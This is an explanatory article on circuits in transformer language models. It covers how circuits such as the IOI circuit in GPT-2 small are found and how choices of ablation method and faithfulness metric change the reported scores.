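# Measuring the modularity and functional fidelity of circuits found in language models

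## What a circuit is and what is claimed for it

A circuit is a small part of a language model's computation that carries out, or is claimed to carry out, one task. The task is usually narrow, such as picking the right name to end a sentence or making a verb agree with its subject. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's internals to work out what procedure the network follows. A language model runs the same large computation for every word it predicts. Circuit researchers propose that most of this computation is irrelevant to any one task, and that a few components, with a few connections among them, carry the task out. If they are right, people can study those components and connections instead of the whole model.

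*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several meanings of "circuit", including a set of interpretable features and the weights between them, the arithmetic inside a single attention head, and a collection of heads. Most recent work uses the word for a subgraph of the model's computation graph, so defining a circuit requires first defining that graph.

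### Turning a transformer into a graph

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each token separately. These components all read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. The residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and whatever the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each possible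 next token, and the logits into probabilities.

A sum can be written out term by term. Yu and colleagues do this for a model with a single layer, two heads h₁ and h₂, and one MLP block f. With x₀ as the input vector, the output is

x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀))

Each component is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Here the input has an edge to each head, the MLP block receives three edges, and the final output receives four, for a total of nine edges. Cutting an edge changes one term in one of these sums. For example, the MLP block can lose h₁ from its input while h₁ still contributes to the final output.

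Attention heads need to be represented in more detail. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at that token and each earlier one, and the match between query and key sets how much weight each token gets. The head then copies a weighted mix of a third set of vectors, the values. All three come from the residual stream, but an earlier component may matter to only one of them. For example, it may change the weights without changing the values. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses graphs that separate each head's query, key and value inputs, and much later work does the same. In the one-layer example, this raises the number of edges from nine to thirteen.

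Real models have far more edges. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019 used in most circuit research, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, and every component can take input from everything before it. That gives 31,320 edges into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the output, which add up to the 32,491 reported in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B, a model a hundred times larger, has 3.88 million.

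A circuit is a subset of a graph of the model's components, so the choice of graph limits what the circuit can show. A graph of attention heads and MLP blocks cannot show which neurons inside a block matter. It also cannot show where in the sentence a head matters, unless it has a separate node for each token position.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The circuit that researchers have studied most is one for indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it by hand in GPT-2 small. The model sees a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and should end it with the other. The prompts come from fifteen templates, in two name orders, and a third kind of prompt serves as the corrupted version:

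- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- ABC: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" (no right answer)

The letters show the order of the names in the sentence, and A is the name to predict. Because both orders are used, a model cannot succeed by always repeating the first name or always repeating the second. The three-name prompt has the same grammar but no repeated name, so no single answer is correct.

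Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They searched for the parts responsible by working backwards from the output, using a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a clean prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the matching three-name prompt, let the swap reach only one chosen destination, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They added the heads whose swaps reduced it most to the circuit, then looked for the heads that fed into those. The search ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven types.

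In the ABBA prompt above, three duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Two previous token heads and four induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. The previous token heads record "John" at the word after its first occurrence, and the induction heads find that record when "John" appears again. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pick up the signal and write into the queries of the three name mover heads, steering their attention away from John. The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

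The remaining two types fit this account less well. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely; Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge against mistakes. Eight backup name movers normally do little but take over when the regular ones are disabled, so the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three regular name movers.

The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output. They left the MLP blocks running throughout, so this figure covers attention heads only. The model cannot do the task at all once every MLP block after the first is removed. The 26 heads explain how names move between positions, but they don't account for much of the other computation the task requires.

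### How researchers find circuits

Finding circuits by hand takes a long time, and since 2023 most circuits have come from algorithms. Conmy and colleagues split the manual procedure into three steps: choosing a task with prompts and a metric, choosing the graph, and testing edges to discard those that do not matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. It works from the output back to the input, corrupting one edge at a time, and permanently deletes an edge if corrupting it shifts the model's predictions by less than a threshold. The researcher sets this threshold, which determines the size of the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

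Testing every edge separately is slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces these tests with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). For each edge, EAP takes the difference between the sender's output on the clean and corrupted prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the metric, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes at that edge. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all edges at once, and the top-scoring edges form the circuit. The estimate is crude because it treats the metric as linear. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better on average than ACDC did.

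The straight-line assumption fails worst where the gradient is near zero at the clean prompt, because an important edge can then score near zero. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several inputs blended between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Five such inputs were enough in their experiments. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to three newer models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) and selects for each the smallest circuit whose faithfulness reaches 85%.

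Learned-mask methods search for a circuit by adjusting all edges together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a number between 0 and 1. An edge at 1 carries its clean activation, an edge at 0 carries the corrupted one, and an edge in between carries a mixture. Training drives most of the numbers to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 then determines which edges stay. Bhaskar and colleagues used the method on CodeLlama-13B and found circuits with about 0.04% of the edges.

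DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, and sets whatever it masks to zero. Its training objective also pushes the complement (everything outside the circuit) towards chance performance on the task. The aim is a circuit that still works when the rest of the model contributes nothing, which Yu and colleagues call a sheaf. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* masks nodes instead of edges, at several scales from whole blocks down to single neurons.

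### Five separate claims

A person who presents a circuit may be claiming up to five things for it, and often leaves some of them unsaid.

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model even after everything outside the circuit is ablated, so that those outside activations no longer carry their normal information. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

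*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that a circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it. The strongest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist anywhere in the model. Minimality is also hard to apply when a model spreads its work across many components, because the group can matter a great deal while hardly any single member does. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how models of three to four billion parameters label sentences from examples in the prompt. About ninety heads read out the answer, and no head contributes more than a small fraction of it directly. Elsewhere in the same circuit, knocking out six heads that Gao and Gao had named did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers.

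Papers mostly make the fourth claim, that the circuit is unique, implicitly by writing "the", as in "the IOI circuit". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that standard evaluations also assume uniqueness, because comparing a new circuit with a known one tests for correctness only if there is a single correct circuit. They report evidence against this assumption. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also report evidence against it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, having found circuits with different edges that perform the same computation.

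Finally, a circuit may be modular, meaning roughly that it is a separate unit that serves its own task and doesn't affect others. Conmy and colleagues come close to this when they describe circuits as "subgraphs with distinct functionality", and Yu and colleagues claim "superior modularity and functional fidelity" for their standalone circuits. Being able to run alone is a weaker property than modularity, because a part of the model can be self-sufficient for one task and still be used for many others.

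A toy model, built around an example from Wang and colleagues, shows how one of these claims can hold while another fails. The model reports whether a name occurs twice in a text. It has two pathways, P and Q, that each detect the repetition independently, and it answers yes if either one does. A third part, R, handles punctuation.

P alone is faithful, since the answers stay the same with Q and R ablated. It is also minimal, because it stops working if it loses any part. But it is not complete, because the model can still do the task using Q when P is removed. It is not unique either, since Q would pass the same tests. P and Q together are complete, but a search for the smallest faithful circuit would discard one of them. If the model also uses P and Q to resolve pronouns, the pair is faithful and complete for the first task but is not a module for it, because removing the pair damages both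 abilities.

The whole model, including R, trivially scores perfectly on two of the claims, faithfulness and completeness, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. It is faithful because nothing lies outside it to ablate, and complete because it includes everything the model uses. But treating the whole model as the circuit explains nothing, because this doesn't identify which parts matter. Some preference for smaller circuits is therefore unavoidable, and this preference excludes Q.

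GPT-2 small behaves much like the toy. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit was more faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26 heads, but it was less complete. When they removed whole types of head, or random sets, from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model's performance fell much less because it still had the backup heads. The larger circuit passed those checks. They then searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, and found some that left the larger circuit's logit difference as much as 3.09 away from the model's, which is 3.56 when the model is intact. The 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete by their hardest test, although it is the one that later work most often treats as correct.

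## Deciding what to remove and what to put in its place

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit depends on how they isolated it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that any such test involves: how finely to divide the model; whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to put in; at which token positions; whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it; and whether to do so in the circuit or in the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

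### Which parts to cut

Granularity is the size of the smallest unit that a test can keep or remove. When that unit is an attention head, a good score supports the claim that certain heads are enough for the task, but the test keeps everything each head does, including anything unrelated to the task. Researchers can test narrower claims by separating a head's query, key and value inputs and measuring what each contributes. Some researchers use smaller units, such as single neurons or sparse features, which are directions in the activations found by training a separate network.

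Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths. Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component, so it tests whether the task needs that component at all. Ablating an edge tests only whether the task needs one particular connection. A path is a chain from input to output, such as the one in the IOI circuit that runs from a previous token head through an induction head and an S-inhibition head to a name mover. To ablate one path without affecting the others that share its heads, a researcher has to redraw the model as a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every path through it. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ablating them is often impractical, and Miller and colleagues left path ablation out of their experiments.

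*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a well-known test that works on paths. The researcher states what each part of the circuit computes, which implies that some changes to the input should make no difference to that part. The procedure works backwards from the output, swapping each activation for one from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, their output can come from any prompt with the repeated name in the same place, even if the name is different. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do the task as well as before. This tests the explanation of the circuit as well as its list of parts, although a wrong hypothesis can still pass if the swaps help on some prompts as much as they hurt on others.

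### Keeping a component or keeping its edges

Many researchers specify a circuit as a list of edges and then test it by keeping or ablating whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. In edge-level evaluation, they kept only the edges the search selected. In source-level evaluation, they kept every outgoing edge of any node that sends a selected edge. If the search selected a single edge, from a head to an MLP block, source-level evaluation would also keep that head's edges to the output and every other later component.

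They used a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. They ran ACDC on five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They repeated the search with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, then kept the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions.

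With only those shared edges kept, the largest model gave the right word about 12% of the time, compared with about 97% under source-level evaluation. The difference was 85 percentage points in the largest model and 22 in the smallest. The gap probably widens because the circuits in larger models leave out more edges, which the looser source-level evaluation then restores. ACDC kept 31% of all edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest.

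The shared edges are only a fragment of each circuit, so the 85 points do not measure the error in published scores for complete circuits. The complete circuits in the largest model averaged 88% at edge level. A fragment that mostly fails the task therefore scored higher on the looser source-level test than the complete circuits did on the stricter edge-level test, so a circuit can have very large gaps and still score well at source level.

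### What value to put in

An ablated component still has to send something to the components after it. To see what the usual replacements delete, split an activation a on prompt x into its average m over a set of prompts and the remainder d:

a(x) = m + d(x)

Mean ablation removes the remainder d(x) and leaves the average m. Resample ablation also leaves m, but replaces d(x) with d(x′), the remainder from another prompt. Zero ablation removes both m and d(x). Since m holds whatever the prompts have in common, mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies from prompt to prompt.

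In the IOI prompts, the next word is always a person's name. Under mean or resample ablation, the complement still supplies this information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also compute that a name comes next and do any general grammatical processing this requires. This larger task needs a larger circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and they confirm this in tiny compiled models whose correct circuit differs between zero and resample ablation.

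The average also depends on the prompts that go into it. Wang and colleagues used about seven three-name prompts per template and averaged each token position separately. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts, probably because an average over a few prompts still reflects the particular names in them, which pushes the model towards wrong answers.

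Resample ablation has a stronger effect in that direction, because d(x′) carries information about the other prompt's answer, which the circuit has to overcome. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares methods for ranking a model's components, the baseline accuracy was about 0 with values from another prompt and about 0.5 with zeros. Values from another prompt favour that prompt's answer, while zeros favour neither, which leaves accuracy at chance. An accuracy of 50% can therefore mean partial success under resample ablation but no success under zero ablation.

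Resampling also requires a choice of corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence locate the ones that track the language. Zeroing a component impairs the output if the component matters for either. In the IOI task, changing every name tests for all the relevant components. Exchanging the roles of the two names can't reveal components that only register which names are present, because the names stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for finding components. For confirming a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

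Some researchers add random noise to the input vectors and use the resulting activations as replacements, but the outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise. Optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists among the alternatives to zeros, inserts the constant that least harms the model's predictions. The remaining harm is then less likely to come from a poor choice of constant.

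### Where in the prompt to cut

Some circuits, including the IOI circuit, specify token positions as well as components. A position-specific test keeps each head only at the positions where the circuit places it and ablates it everywhere else. This tests whether information moves through the sentence as the circuit describes. A test that ignores positions either keeps or ablates each head or edge across the whole prompt, which tests only whether the right components are present. Most ACDC circuits, including those that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, don't specify positions, so a position-specific test can't be applied to them.

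### Destroying the signal or restoring it

The last two choices work together. A researcher can run the model on a clean prompt and insert corrupted activations, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or run it on a corrupted prompt and insert clean activations, which they call denoising. Either can target the circuit or its complement. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations and the result that each should produce if the circuit is right:

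| Prompt | Replacement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted values in the circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Clean values in the circuit | The model succeeds |
| Clean | Corrupted values in the complement | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Clean values in the complement | The model still fails |

The tests in the second and third rows both measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but the third is stricter. It corrupts every edge outside the circuit, so information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. In the second, the clean values restored in the circuit can also travel onward through edges outside it.

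Denoising can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the pair into "Prize". Noising the input, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the earlier steps. A researcher who only denoised single components would therefore find the neuron and miss the head.

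Noising has a different weakness, which is that it can miss a component when another can do the same job. If a component C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks C, so noising finds both, while restoring just one does nothing. If C needs only one of them, corrupting A changes nothing as long as B works, while restoring either one is enough. The second case describes pathways P and Q in the earlier toy model and, roughly, the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Backups usually compensate only in part, so noising can still detect the original component, but it underestimates how much that component normally does.

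*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to search algorithms, most of which use noising alone. It adds a third arrangement, the adder, in which each input contributes part of the effect and both noising and denoising find every input. A search for a small, faithful circuit tends to keep only one branch of each OR, just as it would drop P or Q in the toy model.

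Chen, Zhu and colleagues modified ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to use both noising and denoising. They compared the new circuits with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small. The new circuits were about as faithful, but removing them damaged the model more, which means that they contained more of what the model uses. This improvement in completeness was largest for EAP, which by their analysis misses OR connections entirely when it uses only noising. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR came almost exclusively from heads with the same role, as one would expect if those heads back each other up. The method sorts edges only into these three arrangements, so it would mislabel others, such as a component that responds only when exactly one of its two inputs is active.

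### The IOI circuit under other set-ups

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, changing one choice of method at a time. They kept Wang and colleagues' measure, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablation. The original test ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages, treated each token position separately, and gave 87%.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages lowered it clearly for nodes, but the drop for edges was not statistically significant. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Across these set-ups, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The score also depends on how one averages over prompts, and scores for single prompts vary widely.

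A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, so the ablation has removed something that was reducing that margin. It doesn't mean that the circuit is better. A score below 0% means that the circuit favors the wrong name. Wang and colleagues claimed a circuit made of specific edges at specific positions, and the set-up that best matches this claim gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues think that such results would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

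Edge ablation raised the score here, whereas edge-level evaluation lowered it in the Pythia models. The measures differ, since a recovered logit difference can exceed 100% but accuracy cannot. Still, the two results rule out a simple correction, such as assuming that component-level scores are always too high. In both cases the component-level test included edges outside the subgraph the researchers had specified, and these could raise or lower the score.

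### The dispute over zeros

Yu and colleagues evaluate their circuits with everything else set to zero. They regard this as the proper test because "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves". In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, Yu, Niu and colleagues also argue that patched activations keep traces of the original input. If so, the rest of the model may still be helping a circuit that appears to work alone.

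To support this, they compared the signal on each edge in the clean run with its replacement, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For the IOI task, the similarity was 0.943 with mean ablation, 0.996 with activations from a corrupted prompt, and 0.597 with activations from a completely different sentence.

These figures are weaker evidence of a leak than they seem. A corrupted prompt differs from the clean one by only a few words, so most of the signal ought to stay the same, and the small part that changes may be the part that decides the answer. The model also computes the replacement from the corrupted prompt alone, so the replacement can carry information about the clean prompt only where the two overlap. Whether that overlap includes anything about the answer depends on the corruption. If the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to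 the store, Alice gave a drink to", both candidate names are still present, and the complement can help narrow the answer to those two. Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts replace every name, which prevents this. Researchers can therefore prevent much of the leak by changing the corrupted prompt, without switching to zeros.

The objection to zero ablation is that a model never encounters zeroed activations in normal operation. A head may write nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers will have adapted to it during training. Deleting that vector can disrupt those layers even though it carried no information about the prompt. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises this objection to both zero and mean ablation and favors activations from randomly selected inputs. Conmy and colleagues cite the same argument for swapping in real activations, and Heimersheim and Nanda agree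 that swaps tend to keep the model closer to its usual states. Swaps still take the model somewhat outside those states, because no single prompt would produce the resulting mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

Yu and colleagues reply that a circuit is weak if it performs poorly under zero ablation. When they zeroed everything outside the circuit, the ACDC circuit for IOI chose the right name 51.6% of the time and the EAP circuit 58.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Their own DiscoGP circuit scored 100%. But ACDC and EAP search with patched activations, so nothing in their search favors keeping edges that carry information common to all the prompts. DiscoGP trains its masks under zero ablation, the same condition used in the test. The results show that the ACDC circuit cannot do the task with the rest of the model zeroed, but they leave open whether it contains the right edges for telling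 Mary from John.

Testing both circuits under mean ablation would help to settle this. Yu and colleagues report such a test, in which DiscoGP scores 100% and ACDC again scores exactly 51.6%. But the other two ACDC scores in that comparison match those they report elsewhere for a different task, so the ACDC row may be a copying error and is weak evidence.

Zeros make for a harder test in some studies and an easier one in others, though both sides tend to assume they are harder. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found by resampling reached 88% to 96% accuracy in all but the smallest model. Under mean ablation the circuits' accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and under zeros it fell to near chance in the larger models. But *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the opposite order, with the circuit alone preserving the model's prediction in 33% of cases under zeros and 3% under resampling.

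The explanation in *Through the Looking Glass* is that most of what a model's components write at a given position works against the token the model predicts. Zeroing the complement removes this opposition along with everything else the complement contributes. If a circuit adds 5 to the correct token's logit and the complement subtracts 2, zeroing the complement raises the total from 3 to 5, although the circuit is no better. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models adapt to low-resource languages, reports a similar problem. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads outscored the circuit on several languages when the researchers zeroed all other heads, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the circuit.

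Setting the complement to zero can therefore make a circuit look worse than it is, if the complement supplies background the circuit relies on, or better, if the complement mostly opposes the answer. It also changes how search methods rank. In *Matryoshka attribution*, gradient-based methods that did well with values from another prompt did much worse with zeros.

### Which choices the claim settles

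Some of the six choices follow from what the researcher claims. Miller and colleagues hold that researchers should ablate edges to test a circuit specified as edges, and should test a circuit specified at certain token positions at those positions. Testing faithfulness requires ablating everything outside the circuit, while testing completeness requires removing the circuit itself.

The claim being tested only partly determines the replacement value. Testing whether a circuit works alone requires zeros, which Chen and colleagues use to evaluate standalone circuits. A researcher who claims that certain heads choose between two names, given that a name comes next, should use mean or resample ablation, which leaves the shared information in place. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also uses zeros, but to measure how much performance falls when heads are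 removed. It treats a large fall only as evidence that the model needs those heads "under complete removal", and recommends mean ablation for controlled prompts such as IOI.

The choice between mean and resample ablation is usually unsettled, as are the number of prompts to average over and the exact corrupted prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore defines a circuit's output only under a stated patching setting, which makes the setting part of the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead repeats its main zero-ablation experiments using averages rather than zeros.

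The reruns can be hard to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges specific to one frequency band raised accuracy slightly more on that band than on the others, by 2.3 points in their largest model under resampling. They attribute this advantage to the resampling because the advantage almost disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. But the larger models barely worked under zero ablation, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger than under resampling, at roughly 5 to 7 points, though too uncertain to rule out chance.

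## Turning the circuit's output into a faithfulness score

After ablating the complement, a researcher has two sets of logits for each prompt, one from the full model and one from the circuit. A faithfulness score expresses the gap between them as a single number. Most researchers use one of three measures, which can give completely different results for the same circuit.

### Logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy

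Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and only three words have a realistic chance of coming next. The logits here are invented:

| Next word | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| the | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| John | 11.5 | 8.5 |

Logit difference recovered is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. Both are 3.5 here, so the circuit scores 100%, even though it would output "the" where the model outputs "Mary", because the measure only considers two tokens. Yu and colleagues add that raw logits don't reflect how people use a model, since the model's logits are first converted to probabilities, and that a few extreme prompts can dominate the average.

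KL divergence covers every token. If p(t) is the full model's probability for token t and q(t) is the circuit's, then

KL = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and a perfect match gives 0. In the example, the divergence is about 1.8. Conmy and colleagues used this measure in ACDC, but Yu and colleagues consider it too broad, because a circuit for one task need not match the model on everything else. The divergence in the example comes from the extra probability the circuit gives "the", which wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names.

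A divergence of 1.8 is also hard to interpret alone, since KL has no upper limit. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, converts it into a score by comparing it with the divergence when every edge is cut:

f = 1 − KL / KL(all edges cut)

If cutting every edge gave a divergence of 6, the example circuit would score 70%.

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. Yu and colleagues prefer this measure and call it functional faithfulness. The score depends on which answers are allowed. The example circuit is correct if the only options are Mary and John, but wrong if any word is allowed. Accuracy also ignores the margin, so a circuit that puts Mary ahead by 0.01 counts the same as one that puts her ahead by 10.

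Accuracy is also a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares the circuit with the right answer instead of with the model, so a circuit gains credit for being right where the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore measures how often the circuit and the model choose the same answer, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. On the IOI task under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit and three kinds of automatically found circuit matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2 small's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

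GPT-2 small makes few errors on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so they hardly affect an overall score. The hand-found circuit recovered 95.6% of the normalised logit difference but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. KL divergence does not solve the problem either, because the automatic searches optimised for it and their circuits still missed most errors.

In every IOI set-up, the circuit reproduced the model's errors less often than correct answers with similar margins, so it misses errors not only because they are near-ties that any small disturbance would flip. Adding 63 components to the hand-found circuit, each an attention head at a particular position, raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit explains how GPT-2 small usually succeeds,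 but it leaves out heads that lead the model to particular wrong answers.

### Where zero is on the scale

Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's treats a difference of zero as complete failure. But a model with everything ablated can do worse than zero, because corrupted activations may favour the wrong name. The normalised score puts its zero point at the corrupted output instead:

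F = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −1.5 on the corrupted one, and the circuit's is 2.5. The circuit recovers 4 of the 5 units between the full model's two values, or 80%. Without the corrupted baseline, the score would be 2.5 / 3.5, or 71%.

Weak circuits get higher scores with normalisation than with the simple ratio. A circuit with a logit difference of zero, which does not distinguish between the two names, scores 0% on the simple ratio but 30% on the normalised score. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, the corrupted difference might be −3.5. The circuit at zero would then score 50%, and the circuit at 2.5 would score 86%. The choice of corrupted prompt can therefore affect the score both through the values it supplies to the complement and through the zero point.

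Many researchers use the output of the empty circuit, with everything ablated, as the baseline. This equals the corrupted output if the replacement values come from the corrupted prompt, but not if they are averages or zeros. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore computes a separate baseline for each kind of ablation. The baseline also depends on which components the graph includes. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, search only among attention heads, so their baseline is the output of a model whose heads all carry corrupted values while its MLP blocks run normally.

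The formula is unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly equal, because it divides by a number close to zero. CircuitKIT, a software library described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), marks such scores as invalid. It also marks a score as invalid when the corrupted output is better than the clean one, because the fault then lies with the prompts or the metric, not the circuit.

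### The order of averaging

A researcher with many prompts can average the logit differences first and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average. Take two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

The ratio of the means is (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5), or 89%. The mean of the ratios is (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. The first method gives prompt 1 eight times the weight of prompt 2, because the model's logit difference is eight times as large on prompt 1. The second gives both prompts equal weight, so a prompt on which the model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result.

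Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% faithfulness score as a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher. They also found that the circuit consistently scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, although it is supposed to explain both.

Scores for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, as expected when the model's own logit difference is almost zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting worst-case as well as average performance.

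The ratio of means avoids the extreme outliers, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 8 on one and −1 on the other, the circuit scores 100% while getting one answer wrong. Similarly, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports a score of 101.7% under mean ablation for a hand-found circuit for completing Python docstrings, yet the circuit's answer matched the model's on only 77.1% of the prompts that the model got right.

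Some researchers reduce the problem by filtering their prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* averages the ratios over pairs of prompts, where the clean prompt calls for a person as the next noun and the corrupted one calls for a thing or event. It keeps only pairs where the model's output favors the correct kind of noun on both prompts, so the denominator is always positive, though it can still be small. For GPT-2 small, the filter kept 4,721 of 9,532 pairs. The score therefore describes the circuit only on prompts where the model succeeds.

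### Looking for the worst prompts

An average can also hide rare failures. To find them, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sampled 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of three published circuits, tested all one million clean-corrupted pairs, and examined those with the highest KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. Because this method samples prompts at random, it can miss failures that a deliberate search would find.

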